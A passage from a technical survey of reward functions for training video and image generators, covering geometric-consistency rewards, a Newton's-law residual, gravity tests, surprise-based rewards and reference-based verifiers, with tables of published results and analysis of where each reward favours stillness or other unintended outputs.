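Kupyn and colleagues report that their model also improved on prompts with moving objects, winning about 58% of overall comparisons judged by VideoReward on three benchmarks. *VGGRPO* (An, Kupyn and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on 200 prompts chosen to include difficult movement, such as a snowboarder carving through powder, and compared it with the paper's own new reward. The percentages in the table are win rates against the untrained model, as judged by VideoReward.

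| Generator and reward | Static scenes, motion | Moving scenes, visual quality | Moving scenes, motion | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1B, untrained | – | – | – | 0.923 |
| Wan2.1-1B, epipolar | 55.8% | 45.5% | 43.0% | 0.882 |
| Wan2.1-1B, VGGRPO | 66.8% | 57.0% | 63.0% | 0.905 |
| Wan2.2-5B, untrained | – | – | – | 0.869 |
| Wan2.2-5B, epipolar | 59.0% | 38.0% | 54.5% | 0.760 |
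| Wan2.2-5B, VGGRPO | 68.4% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 0.842 |

On difficult moving scenes, the epipolar reward made the smaller generator worse than before training. It improved the larger generator's motion but lowered its visual quality and removed much of its movement. The benefit of training on static scenes therefore seems to carry over only to scenes with moderate movement. Kupyn took part in both studies, so careless reproduction of the method is unlikely to explain these results.

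VGGRPO's reward uses Any4D, a reconstruction network that also estimates how objects move. The program removes the moving regions, combines the remaining points into one model of the scene and projects this model into each frame. It then compares the resulting depths with those Any4D estimated for that frame. The score is the average error of the three worst frames, so a brief fault isn't averaged out in a long video.

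A second reward measures how smoothly the camera moves. If v_i is the camera's movement between frames i and i+1, the program averages

‖v_i − v_(i−1)‖ / (‖v_i‖ + ‖v_(i−1)‖)

over the video and does the same for rotation. A camera at constant speed gives 0, and one that reverses direction at every frame gives 1. This is a preference about filming rather than a law of geometry, and footage that a user wants to look hand-held would lose reward.

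An and colleagues compute both rewards from the latents, the generator's compressed internal representation of the video, without producing the frames. They had found that small changes to the latents, barely visible in the frames, sharply reduced Any4D's accuracy. A version of Any4D trained to read the latents directly was much more stable. This version still can't check the objects that the program removes, so the geometry reward would not change if a snowboarder grew a third leg.

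*GeoFlow* (Ackermann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) accounts for moving objects by adding an appearance check. The first part of its reward estimates how each pixel would move if only the camera moved, and compares this with the pixel's actual movement and depth. The second part follows each pixel to its new position and uses the image network DINOv2 to test whether it still looks like part of the same thing. A video can show a bicycle crossing the frame, but it loses reward if the wheels lose their shape. The total reward is the average of the two parts.

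Ackermann and colleagues also trained the same generator on an epipolar reward. *GeoFlow* reached a lower Sampson error, 2.71 against 3.09, even though the epipolar reward targets that error directly. But *GeoFlow* started all the videos in a GRPO group from the same random noise, while the epipolar reward was unstable in that set-up and needed separate noise for each video. With separate noise, *GeoFlow*'s error was 3.43, so its advantage on this measure came from the training set-up, although it stayed slightly ahead on MEt3R.

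The reward does not penalize stillness, and a motionless video gets the maximum score from both parts. The next table compares versions of the reward on two consistency errors and on average pixel movement between frames.

| Reward | MEt3R error | Sampson error | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.21 | 5.45 | 6.9 pixels |
| Camera-motion part only | 6.79 | 3.83 | 5.8 pixels |
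| Both parts | 4.59 | 2.71 | 2.6 pixels |
| Appearance part only | 4.28 | 2.35 | 1.9 pixels |
| Both parts, different depth network | 3.42 | 1.61 | 1.8 pixels |

In these runs, less movement always went with lower errors. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off at the extreme, but argue that the fall in measured movement from 6.9 to 2.6 pixels is misleading because drifting textures and wobbling backgrounds had inflated the first figure. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to rate movement and ignore these artefacts, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one, for example 6.5 against 6.0 on short prompts for moving scenes. This plausibly explains part of the fall, but the explanation depends on how well Gemini separates wanted movement from artefacts.

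Another of their measurements suggests that some of the apparent gain came from the moving objects. On short prompts for moving scenes, training reduced the ordinary Sampson error by 46%, but by only 16% when the researchers excluded moving objects from the measurement. On long prompts, the reductions were 47% with the objects and 35% without them. The objects may have kept their shape better or moved less, and either change would lower the error.

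The reward can also penalise movement that belongs in the scene. Ackermann and colleagues give the example of a tent waving in the wind. The tent is neither a rigid background nor a separate moving object, and training may remove its movement. Turbulent water and large fires cause the same problem. Opening a drawer reveals contents that were not visible in earlier frames, so the program cannot match them and the reward becomes unreliable.

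## Newton's laws as an error term on video motion

The geometric checks work best when nothing in the scene moves, so they are little use for judging whether a dropped ball falls properly. In December 2025, Le and colleagues proposed NewtonRewards, a reward for moving objects. It turns a law of motion into an equation that the video should satisfy, and penalises the video by how much it violates that equation.

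### From a constant force to three velocities

The program first gets velocities from optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel from one frame to the next. A frozen network called RAFT produces the estimates. A pixel on a falling ball might have a flow of 4 pixels downwards, while a pixel on the wall behind it has a flow of 0.

Newton's second law states that acceleration equals force divided by mass. If the force on an object is constant, its acceleration a is constant too, and its velocity v changes by the same amount in every interval Δt:

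v_(t+1) = v_t + aΔt

v_t = v_(t−1) + aΔt

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes a:

v_(t+1) − 2v_t + v_(t−1) = 0

The program replaces each velocity with the optical flow φ and squares the length of what is left over, which gives the residual:

R = ‖φ_(t+1) − 2φ_t + φ_(t−1)‖²

The next table applies the rule to one point on a ball. Positive numbers are downward velocities in pixels per frame, and the last column shows the result before squaring.

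| What the ball does | Three successive velocities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls under gravity | 2, 4, 6 | 6 − 8 + 2 = 0 |
| Falls with a fifth of that acceleration | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 | 1.2 − 1.6 + 0.4 = 0 |
| Hangs in the air | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Sinks at a steady speed | 5, 5, 5 | 5 − 10 + 5 = 0 |
| Accelerates upwards | −2, −4, −6 | −6 + 8 − 2 = 0 |
| Lurches downwards | 2, 4, 9 | 9 − 8 + 2 = 3 |
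| Bounces off the floor | 4, 6, −5 | −5 − 12 + 4 = −13 |

The residual checks only that acceleration is constant, so the rule catches the lurch but also accepts a ball that hangs in the air or accelerates upwards. Removing a from the equations lets the program work without the frame rate or the size of the scene, but it also removes the strength and direction of gravity.

RAFT and the formula are both differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to the video would change the residual. Le and colleagues could therefore minimise the residual directly, instead of comparing finished samples as GRPO does. This gives the generator more precise feedback, though it could also make errors in RAFT easier to exploit.

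### Fixed pixels and moving objects

The derivation follows one object through time, but the program compares flow at fixed pixels. Le and colleagues compute the residual over the entire frame, which they justify by the still background and fixed camera. But a moving ball enters and leaves pixels, so even correct motion produces a residual around its edges.

Suppose a ball 20 pixels tall moves down at a steady 4 pixels per frame, and RAFT estimates its flow perfectly. A pixel that the ball has just reached has flows of 0, 0 and 4, so its residual is 4. A pixel that the ball reached one frame earlier has flows of 0, 4 and 4, so its residual is −4. The same happens at the rear edge, and of the pixels the ball touches, only those it covers in all three frames have a residual of zero. In each column through the middle of the ball, four strips of 4 pixels have a squared residual of 16 per pixel,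 for a total of 256. Halving the speed to 2 pixels per frame cuts the total to 32, an eighth as much, and a stationary ball has no penalty.

The fixed-pixel comparison therefore favours slow movement even when the faster movement is correct. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that existing video rewards in general tend to suppress motion. A program can avoid the edge effect by tracking the object. *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (2026), which proposes a test for generated videos, calculates acceleration from the object's estimated 3D position and measures it relative to a reference scale, so that slowing everything down does not automatically improve the result.

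The formula also mishandles landings. The training clips last two seconds, but an object dropped from 1.5 metres, the greatest height in the free-fall set, lands in about 0.55 seconds, and the formula makes no exception for what happens afterwards. A correct bounce with velocities 4, 6, −5 and −3 gives errors of −13 and then 13, whereas a ball that sinks through the floor at 4, 6, 8 and 10 gives zero both times.

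Constant acceleration in the world produces constant acceleration in the image only if the object's distance from the camera barely changes. Suppose a ball rolls towards the camera at a constant speed, one metre to the side of the lens axis. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, it appears 300, 400, 600 and 1,200 pixels from the centre of the image when it is 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres away. The flows are 100, 200 and 600, which give a result of 300 even though the ball never accelerated. Le and colleagues avoid this by filming every scene from the side with a fixed camera, so their results apply only to that kind of shot.

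### Vanishing objects and the "mass" term

When Le and colleagues trained on the residual alone, the generator converged to a degenerate solution in which objects either barely moved or disappeared from the video, since an empty scene has no velocities to penalise. Average speed fell by 67%, from 0.102 to 0.034 on their scale.

Their remedy is a second term, which they call mass conservation. V-JEPA 2, a frozen video network, converts each frame into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. The program does the same for a simulated video and penalises the difference:

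R_mass = (1/T) × Σ ‖z_gen,t − z_sim,t‖²

Here z_gen,t and z_sim,t are the descriptions of frame t in the generated and simulated videos, and T is the number of frames. If the ball disappears, the two descriptions no longer match.

The name is misleading, because the term measures visual similarity. A hollow steel ball and a solid one can look identical, so their appearance does not reveal their mass. Mass also does not affect any of the five kinds of motion in the experiment. Every object falls with acceleration g if air resistance is negligible, and an object sliding down a slope at angle θ with friction coefficient μ accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), regardless of its mass. The second term is useful because it keeps the object visible, but it makes the full reward partly reference-based.

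Adding it stopped the collapse, but the average speed with both terms was 0.071, still 30% below the starting value. Some of the lost movement may have been unwanted jitter. Le and colleagues give no average speed for the simulated videos, so it is unclear how much of the reduction was correct.

The explanation does not fully account for the horizontal residual. Without the second term, the vertical residual fell from 0.00114 to 0.00033, but the horizontal residual nearly doubled, from 0.00051 to 0.00099. If the objects had simply stopped, both should have fallen. Sudden disappearances may have produced false horizontal flow, but this was not tested.

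### Results on simulated and real falls

Le and colleagues used a physics simulator to build NewtonBench-60K, a data set of 50,000 training videos and 10,000 test videos. The videos are divided equally among free fall, horizontal throws, upward throws at an angle, sliding down a ramp and sliding up one. Half of the test videos use the same ranges of height, speed and angle as the training set. The other half go beyond those ranges, for example with ramps steeper than 45 degrees.

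Le and colleagues first fine-tuned OpenSora, an open video generator, on the simulated videos, then continued training with different rewards. Three of them came from *PISA Experiments*, an earlier study of falling objects. These rewards compare the optical flow, estimated depth or object outline in the generated video with that in its simulated counterpart. To measure the results, the researchers tracked the object's centre and compared its path with its path in the simulation.

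| Training after fine-tuning | Position error | Overlap with the correct outline | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Comparison of optical flow | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.280 | 2.72 |
| Comparison of depth | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.288 | 3.47 |
| Comparison of outlines | 0.110 | 0.114 | 0.280 | 3.29 |
| "Mass" term only | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.279 | 3.33 |
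| Constant-acceleration residual only | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Both terms | 0.096 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 3.04 |

With both terms, the model had the lowest position and velocity errors. This is better evidence than a lower residual, because the test uses a different measuring tool and follows the object instead of comparing fixed pixels. The test also compares the motion with a simulation that has the correct gravity, so a ball that accelerated upwards would score badly. The improvement averaged 9.75% across the four measures in the table and a further measure of shape.

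A single physical measure can be misleading, as the acceleration column shows. Training on the residual alone reduced the acceleration error by 24%, the largest improvement in the table, but objects vanished in that run. Training with both terms reduced it by only 8%. Jitter probably explains much of the difference. At 16 frames per second, calculating acceleration multiplies a one-frame position error by at least 256, so an object that hardly moves can have a lower acceleration error than one that follows roughly the right path unsteadily.

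The improved scores are still low. After training with both terms, the generated object's overlap with the correct outline averaged 0.127, where 1 would be a perfect match. Le and colleagues report no error ranges, so the smaller differences between rewards may be due to chance.

On the test videos outside the training ranges, the full reward improved the five measures by 8.6% on average. The velocity error fell by 10% and the acceleration error by 16%, but the overlap rose only from 0.100 to 0.103. The comparison includes only the fine-tuned model, so it does not show whether the other rewards would have generalised as well. All the scenes also came from the same simulator and had the same fixed side view.

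Little of the improvement on simulated videos carried over to a test on 361 real videos of falling objects, collected for *PISA Experiments*. Position error fell by 1.0%, velocity error by 2.4% and acceleration error by 1.4%. Overlap rose from 0.020 to 0.024, a relative gain of 19%, but the generated object was still almost never in the right place. The model trained with both terms did better than the other versions on this test. Le and colleagues did not ask people to compare the videos.

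### The strength of gravity

Objects in generated videos often move with a constant but wrong acceleration. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, 2025) gave video generators a first frame with a ball at a known height h, measured the time t it took to land, and calculated the strength of gravity in the video as g_eff = 2h/t². The untrained generators averaged between 0.38 and 2.27 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth.

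Objects in videos generated by Wan 5B fell with an average acceleration of 1.81 m/s². At that rate, a ball dropped from two metres takes about 1.5 seconds to land instead of 0.64. If its speed increases at a constant rate throughout the fall, its constant-acceleration residual is still zero at every point on the ball.

Slow falls could be an artefact of playback speed, since nothing in a generated video fixes how long a frame should last. Thozhiyoor and colleagues therefore estimated one correction factor per generator from 30 of the drops and applied it to the other 45. The average moved closer to Earth's gravity for several generators, but the individual values still varied widely. A second test needed no units at all. Two balls fell from different heights in the same video, and their landing times should satisfy

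t_1² / t_2² = h_1 / h_2

A ball dropped from four times the height should take twice as long to land, whatever the frame rate, scale or strength of gravity. Most generators failed this test. The constant-acceleration rule would not detect the failure, because a ball with velocities of 2, 4 and 6 and another with velocities of 1, 2 and 3 both satisfy it, even though they accelerate at different rates.

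Examples of correct falls can teach the generator what the residual leaves out. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues fine-tuned Wan 5B on just 100 clips of a single falling ball, the average gravity in its videos rose from 1.81 to 6.43, although individual values still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64. The training also helped with two-ball drops and slopes. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, the 50,000 simulated videos probably also taught the generator gravity's direction and strength before the reward began to smooth the motion.

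### Collisions, pendulums and pairs of objects

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, extended the two-object test to eight kinds of motion, using 529 scenes derived from real recordings. In one, two blocks of different mass slide down identical slopes. They should arrive together, because mass does not affect their acceleration. In six of the eight tests, two quantities F_1 and F_2 should be equal, and the score is

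S = 1 − |F_1 − F_2| / (|F_1| + |F_2|)

If the blocks take 10 and 12 frames to arrive, the score is 1 − 2/22, or about 0.91. Each block may look convincing by itself, so the fault is visible only when the two are compared.

The best of six generators, Wan2.2-14B, averaged 0.42, although all six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality. They did worst on momentum, where none scored above 0.08. In that test, a ball rolls down a ramp and pushes a block, and a faster ball should push the block further.

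The constant-acceleration rule holds throughout the motion in only four of the eight situations in these tests: free fall, thrown objects, sliding and rolling down a slope. In the other four, acceleration changes abruptly when a ball bounces or hits a block, and continuously while a pendulum swings or a weight bobs on a spring. A generator trained on the rule would lose reward for showing any of these four motions correctly. The model that Le and colleagues trained was not among the six generators, so its score on *Principia* is unknown.

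Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, built a reward that includes collisions, though it compares the object's path with real footage. Their program recognises a collision by a sudden change in acceleration, which the constant-acceleration rule penalises. They found that a reward based on average distance from the correct path made the generator more likely to produce simple straight movements and less likely to produce collisions. They therefore tripled the weight of frames in which objects collide and doubled the weight of the frames just before and after. The evidence for this change comes mainly from example videos. On the test set, it reduced the average distance from the correct path only from 15.41 to 15.03 pixels.

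A checker could also choose its rule to suit the scene. In *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the prompt and lists what should happen physically before the system processes any frames. Frozen networks then track the objects, and the program can take eleven kinds of physical measurement from the tracks. Such a system could apply the constant-acceleration rule to a ball's flight and a different rule to its bounce, but it would depend on the language model to list the right requirements, as a checklist reward does.

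### How well people and judges see physical errors

Le and colleagues justify their reward by arguing that neither people nor vision-language models can "precisely evaluate how well physical constraints are being followed" unless a violation is extreme. Research on perception supports part of this claim. *Visual Acceleration Perception for Simple and Complex Motion Patterns* cites an experiment in which people noticed acceleration only when the initial and final speeds differed by at least 25%, although people can distinguish two constant speeds that differ by as little as 4% to 7%. A ball that speeds up from 40 to 48 pixels per frame may therefore seem to move at a constant speed, but a program can easily measure the change.

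People's perception of falling is also biased. In *A visual bias for falling objects*, Phan, Jörges and colleagues (2024) found that a ball moving down had to accelerate more than a ball moving up before its speed seemed constant. A person judging generated videos by eye could therefore miss a fall that accelerates too little.

People are more sensitive to some errors than to others, however. In *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies*, observers accepted a wide range of playback speeds as natural for most scenes, but a narrower range for falling objects and human movement. *Multisensory Integration and Internal Models for Sensing Gravity Effects in Primates* describes experiments in which people rated a pendulum as less natural when it swung too fast or too slowly for its length. A fall with a fifth of Earth's gravity may well look wrong to people, even though it satisfies the constant-acceleration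 rule.

Current vision-language judges do fairly badly. *Principia* gave four of them real and simulated videos, some of them made to break a physical law, and asked whether each video obeyed the law. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 66% of the time, and the other three between 50% and 55%. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 90% on springs to 47% on rolling cylinders, so a judge might be usable for some kinds of motion.

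The claim by Le and colleagues is therefore strongest for small irregularities in speed, which their program can measure and people often miss. It is a weaker argument for replacing people altogether. Anyone watching would notice a ball that disappears, rises by itself or sinks through the floor, but the residual does not penalise these errors and can even reward them.

### Rewards that measure surprise

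Other developers use a network trained to predict how videos continue, so they don't have to choose an equation. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a reward of this kind, WMReward, which uses V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 receives the first part of a generated clip and predicts the features of the rest. The reward is high if the predicted features are close to the actual ones, on the assumption that physically plausible events are easier to predict. The method needs no reference video and in principle covers collisions, cloth and liquids.

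However, a plain wall is also easy to predict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, give examples in which WMReward preferred the less plausible of two videos. In one pair, the better video showed a cup being compressed under a load. To correct for easy scenery, their method repeats single frames from each video to make motionless clips, then measures how well V-JEPA 2 predicts those. The basic score is

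B = E_static − E_video

where E is the average prediction error. Suppose one video has an error of 0.20 and its motionless clips have 0.10, while another has 0.30 and 0.28. WMReward would choose the first because 0.20 is lower. *SPAR* would choose the second, since its score is −0.02 rather than −0.10. The full method also gives extra weight to the parts of the image with the largest errors, where objects may be touching or changing shape.

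The researchers generated three videos for each input with MiniMax-H3 and used each method to select one. Physics-IQ Verified compares the selected video with a real recording, while automatic judges score the videos in the other two benchmarks.

| Method of choosing | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2 Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.59 | 62.08 | 59.81 |
| GeoPhys | 42.62 | 63.75 | 58.33 |
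| WMReward | 42.88 | 61.88 | 61.11 |
| *SPAR* | 44.47 | 65.00 | 62.78 |

GeoPhys measures how smoothly a video's image features change, which is similar to the constant-acceleration rule. *SPAR* was the only method that clearly beat random choice on all three benchmarks, but the margins are modest. Its lead over WMReward on VideoPhy-2 Hard is three videos out of 180.

These results come from choosing among finished videos, and training would be a harder test. A frozen video is identical to its own motionless clips, so its basic *SPAR* score is zero. If V-JEPA 2 usually predicts movement less accurately than stillness, as seems likely, most moving videos have negative scores and the frozen one scores higher. *Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026), a report on an interactive video generator, already uses a reward modelled on WMReward in training. It combines the reward with a term that keeps the output close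 to that of a reference model, which should make a collapse into frozen video less likely.

Some developers instead combine several narrow measures for one kind of subject. *PhyMotion* (2026) averages three scores for human movement, which a developer can track separately during training to see whether one rises while another falls. *FluidGen* (2026) combines thirteen measures for liquids and uses the total to choose better and worse videos for DPO. Its generator produces a velocity map along with the picture, and the reward is calculated from this map, so no separate network estimates the motion. This removes the errors of a flow network such as RAFT, but the generator now supplies the measurements used to grade it. It could learn to produce a plausible velocity map for water that still moves wrongly in the picture.

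## Comparison with a recorded or known outcome

An equation or a checklist leaves out much of what makes an output correct. Developers can instead give the checker an example of a correct outcome and reward outputs that match it, which is closer to using an answer key in mathematics. NewtonRewards partly did this by comparing the appearance of each generated object with that of a simulated one.

A mismatch with the known outcome shows that an output is wrong only if no other outcome would be correct. A Sudoku puzzle with enough digits filled in has one solution, so any other grid is wrong. A ball rolling off a table can land in many places, so a video that differs from one recording may still show a possible fall.

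### Free-text answers with a written reference

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on school mathematics and on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. Every question had a reference answer, but a program often could not match responses against it. The mathematics references in the test set averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with one word in a common set of arithmetic problems. Only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the college questions had a single numerical answer suitable for a rule-based check.

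The researchers tried two rules anyway. The first gives a reward of 1 if the response contains the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The second gives partial credit using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose the reference is "demand falls when the price rises". The response "demand rises when the price falls" has a Jaccard similarity of 1 because it uses the same words, although it reverses the meaning. "Higher prices reduce demand" is correct but scores only 0.11, because it shares one word out of nine.

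Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.4% of the mathematics questions correctly. Training with the first rule raised this to 57.2%, but training with Jaccard similarity lowered it to 41.7%, probably because its partial credit rewarded shared wording rather than shared meaning.

Su and colleagues' alternative is a generative verifier, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the last line of the response, and then answers 1 for a match or 0 for no match. Its probability for that answer gives a soft score:

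r = P(1) if the verifier answers 1

r = 1 − P(0) if the verifier answers 0

If the verifier answers 1, for a match, with a probability of 0.95, the response's score is 0.95. If that probability is 0.6, the score is 0.6. If the verifier answers 0 with a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.2. The reasoning before the last line does not affect the score.

Checking an answer should be easier with a reference than without one. Su and colleagues argue that a judge without a reference has to find the first mistake in the response, which takes much of the skill needed to solve the problem. When they gave Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o the same references, Cohen's kappa between the two models' verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement, was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the college questions. This agreement is high, but both judges are language models, and it would not reveal mistakes they share.

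The size of the verifier still mattered. Training with the 72-billion-parameter model as verifier produced 62.7% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter one. To get a verifier that needed less compute, the researchers collected 160,000 of the large model's verdicts during a training run and fine-tuned a small model on them. The responses being judged came from a model still in training, so the small verifier's training data included some of the odd formats that training produces.

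The best trained models beat much larger open models, including Qwen2.5-72B, by up to 8 percentage points. But Qwen2.5-72B also graded the test answers, so part of the gain could come from the trained models exploiting errors that Qwen2.5-72B shares with the small verifier trained on its verdicts.

Su and colleagues also found that the verifier's soft scores held up better than exact matching as the training data grew, especially for unstructured answers. False rejections by exact matching are a likely explanation, because they penalise correct answers during training. Adding free-form questions produces more of these rejections and further encourages the model to give short answers that a rule can match.

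A verifier that understands paraphrase can still reject a correct answer if a question has several and the reference gives only one. The college questions were originally multiple-choice, and the researchers removed the wrong options. "Which of these drugs lowers blood pressure?" has one right answer among four options but dozens without them, and a verifier that follows the reference would reject all but one. It is unclear how many questions have this fault.

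### Overlap between a generated video and a real one

For video, the reference can be a recording of what happened next. The *Physics-IQ* benchmark, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), contains recordings of 66 physical experiments. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), 38 involve solid objects, 15 involve fluids, and the rest cover optics, heat and magnetism. In the usual test, a generator receives one frame and a description, and continues the scene for five seconds.

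The measurement step marks every pixel that changes noticeably between neighbouring frames. If A is the set of marked pixels in the real video and B the set in the generated one, the rule step computes

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is Jaccard similarity again, with pixels in place of words. Two moving regions of 100 pixels each that share 50 cover 150 pixels together, so their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Both motions may still obey the laws of physics, and the generated ball may just have rolled a little further to the left.

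The benchmark computes three overlaps and a pixel error. The first overlap measures only where something moved over the whole clip. The second compares the clips frame by frame, so a ball that follows the right path one second late can score 1 on the first and almost 0 on the second. The third also includes how often each pixel was active. The pixel error is the average squared difference between the two videos' pixel values.

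The researchers filmed each experiment twice with the same set-up, which shows how much correct videos differ. The two real takes had average overlaps of only about 66%, 53% and 57% on the three measures. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, therefore divides a generated video's overlap by the overlap between the two real takes. A generated video with 33% overlap scores 0.5 if the real takes overlap by 66%, and the score on each measure cannot exceed 1.

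The second take accounts for chance variation in one set-up, but it cannot correct for an unclear prompt. Rädsch and colleagues found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't give the ball's speed, and a generator produced a ball that stopped. In 59 of the recordings, something unrelated to the experiment moved, such as the tool that had released the object, and a generator lost points for not reproducing that movement. After the researchers corrected the prompts, recordings and scoring, the generator that had ranked first of six fell to third.

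### Training on the recorded continuation

*Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) turned these measures into a reward. Its system, CoDance, starts from the open model Cosmos3-Nano. A vision-language model, called the reasoner, looks at the first frame and rewrites the prompt to describe what should happen, and a generator then produces the video. For each scene, the reasoner writes eight prompts and the generator makes eight videos from each, 64 in total. The generator learns from differences between videos with the same prompt, while the reasoner learns which prompts lead to better videos on average.

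The first reward is the average of four terms:

r = (1 − pixel error + overlap_1 + overlap_2 + overlap_3) / 4

Unlike the benchmark, this formula does not divide by the overlap of a second take, so with the average figures above, a second real take would score only about 0.69. A motionless video has no overlap with a moving scene, so it scores at most 0.25. This is an advantage over the geometric and constant-acceleration checks, which a motionless video satisfies perfectly.

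Overlap can also hide errors because it depends on where pixels change, not on what is moving. Suppose a ball hits a duck in the real video, and four generated videos have the hypothetical overlap scores below.

| Generated video | Overlap | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The ball hits the duck, as in the recording | 0.7 | 1.26 |
| The ball passes through the duck | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| The ball rolls more slowly and stops short | 0.3 | −0.29 |
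| Nothing moves | 0 | −1.45 |

Training would reinforce the impossible video and discourage the slow ball, which breaks no law.

A second reward is meant to catch errors like the ball passing through the duck. A tracking network follows a grid of points through both videos, and the program compares the distances between pairs of points, the moments when they come closest and their final displacements. If d is the distance between two points in the generated video, d* the distance in the recording and s the spacing of the grid, the distance score is

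1 − ½ × average of ( |d − d*| + |exp(−d/s) − exp(−d*/s)| )

The exponential term makes the score sensitive to contact. With s = 0.05, if a ball comes within 0.01 of the duck in the recording but only within 0.05 in the generated video, the plain difference is 0.04 and the exponential difference is 0.45. If the distances were 0.40 and 0.44, the plain difference would still be 0.04, but the exponential difference would be almost zero.

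Hu and colleagues trained on about 1,250 videos of physical events and 3,000 of robots handling objects, none of them from the tests. They first fine-tuned the model on these videos, then applied reinforcement learning. The first five rows of the table use the benchmark's scale, on which a higher score is better for every measure, including pixel error.

| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
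|---|---|---|---|
| Where things move | 45.2 | 44.3 | 60.2 |
| Where and when | 26.5 | 38.0 | 50.0 |
| Where and how often | 31.3 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
| Pixel error | 36.3 | 35.6 | 34.5 |
| Overall score | 34.8 | 37.6 | 48.3 |
| Separate judge, GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| Success in two robot tasks | 14.0% | 22.5% | 41.5% |

The overall score is the highest in Hu and colleagues' comparison, 7.7 points above the next system. The comparison omits *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), which had reached 45.5 in September, so the lead over earlier work is probably closer to three points.

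Pixel error got slightly worse even though it was part of the reward, probably because the formula gave it too little influence. In tests by Rädsch and colleagues, the pixel errors of six generators exceeded that of a second real take by only 0.005 to 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in overlap are much larger, so they dominate the average.

The last two rows are more informative because the reward used the benchmark's own measures. The judge was not used in training, and its separate rating for physical plausibility rose from 40.4 to 66.2. But it was given two real takes alongside each generated video, and two of its five ratings were for fidelity to the recorded event and its path, so its scores also favoured the recorded outcome.

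The robot tasks involved adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. A controller chose the robot's movements from the video model's internal features, and success depended on whether the robot completed the task, not on resemblance to a recording. Fine-tuning on the same videos gave a much smaller improvement, so the model seems to have learned something useful about how objects respond to actions from the reward itself.

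Most of the gain on the benchmark came from the reasoner. The trained reasoner scored 45.4 with the original generator, whereas the trained generator scored 37.6 with the original reasoner. Generally better wording is unlikely to explain this, since Rädsch and colleagues gained only about one point by having Claude Opus 4.8 expand the prompts for the same base model. The reasoner apparently learned to give this generator more useful guidance about each scene.

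The value of tracking points is less certain. In a simpler version of the training, the model scored 42.8 with the overlap reward alone, 40.1 with the tracking reward alone and 41.3 with both. The combination reached 48.3 only after the researchers normalised the two rewards separately, and they did not test the overlap reward alone in the full set-up.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible continuation that differs from the recording can score lower than one that follows it. They add that agreement with the recording "does not guarantee physical correctness", as the ball passing through the duck shows.

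### Puzzles with one correct picture

Some visual tasks have rules that determine the final picture. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image editor on six such tasks in October 2026, including drawing the path through a maze, filling in a 4×4 Sudoku and drawing a structure of cubes as seen from one side. The reward is the share of rules on a checklist that a vision-language judge finds satisfied.

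An ordinary checklist judge would have to solve the puzzle before it could grade the picture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues divide its error into reasoning error, made in working out the solution, and judgment error, made in comparing the picture with that solution. Showing the judge the correct picture removes only the reasoning error.

In one example, the correct side view of a cube structure is a 3×3 grid with seven filled cells, and the generated picture gets eight of the nine cells right. Without the correct picture, the judge marked a correctly empty cell as wrong and gave 7/9. With the correct picture, it gave the right score, 8/9, but its written summary mixed up which of the two pictures had the mismatched cell filled.

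The evidence that the judge's verdicts improve in general is indirect. It comes from the editors trained with each version of the reward.

| Task | Fine-tuned editor | Judge without the correct picture | Judge with the correct picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 56.8 | 67.8 | 85.3 |
| Sudoku | 63.6 | 77.7 | 90.0 |
| Auxiliary lines in geometry | 57.6 | 67.0 | 76.2 |
| Next figure in a sequence | 46.5 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
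| Word search | 37.4 | 50.9 | 62.2 |
| Side view of a cube structure | 42.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |

Using the correct picture raised scores by 13 points on average. On harder versions that the researchers had kept out of training, the average rose by 15 points, from 36 to 51, so the editor had learned more than the puzzles it practised. The gains were smaller on two existing image-editing benchmarks, where overall scores rose from 11.7 to 15.0 and from 62.4 to 65.2.

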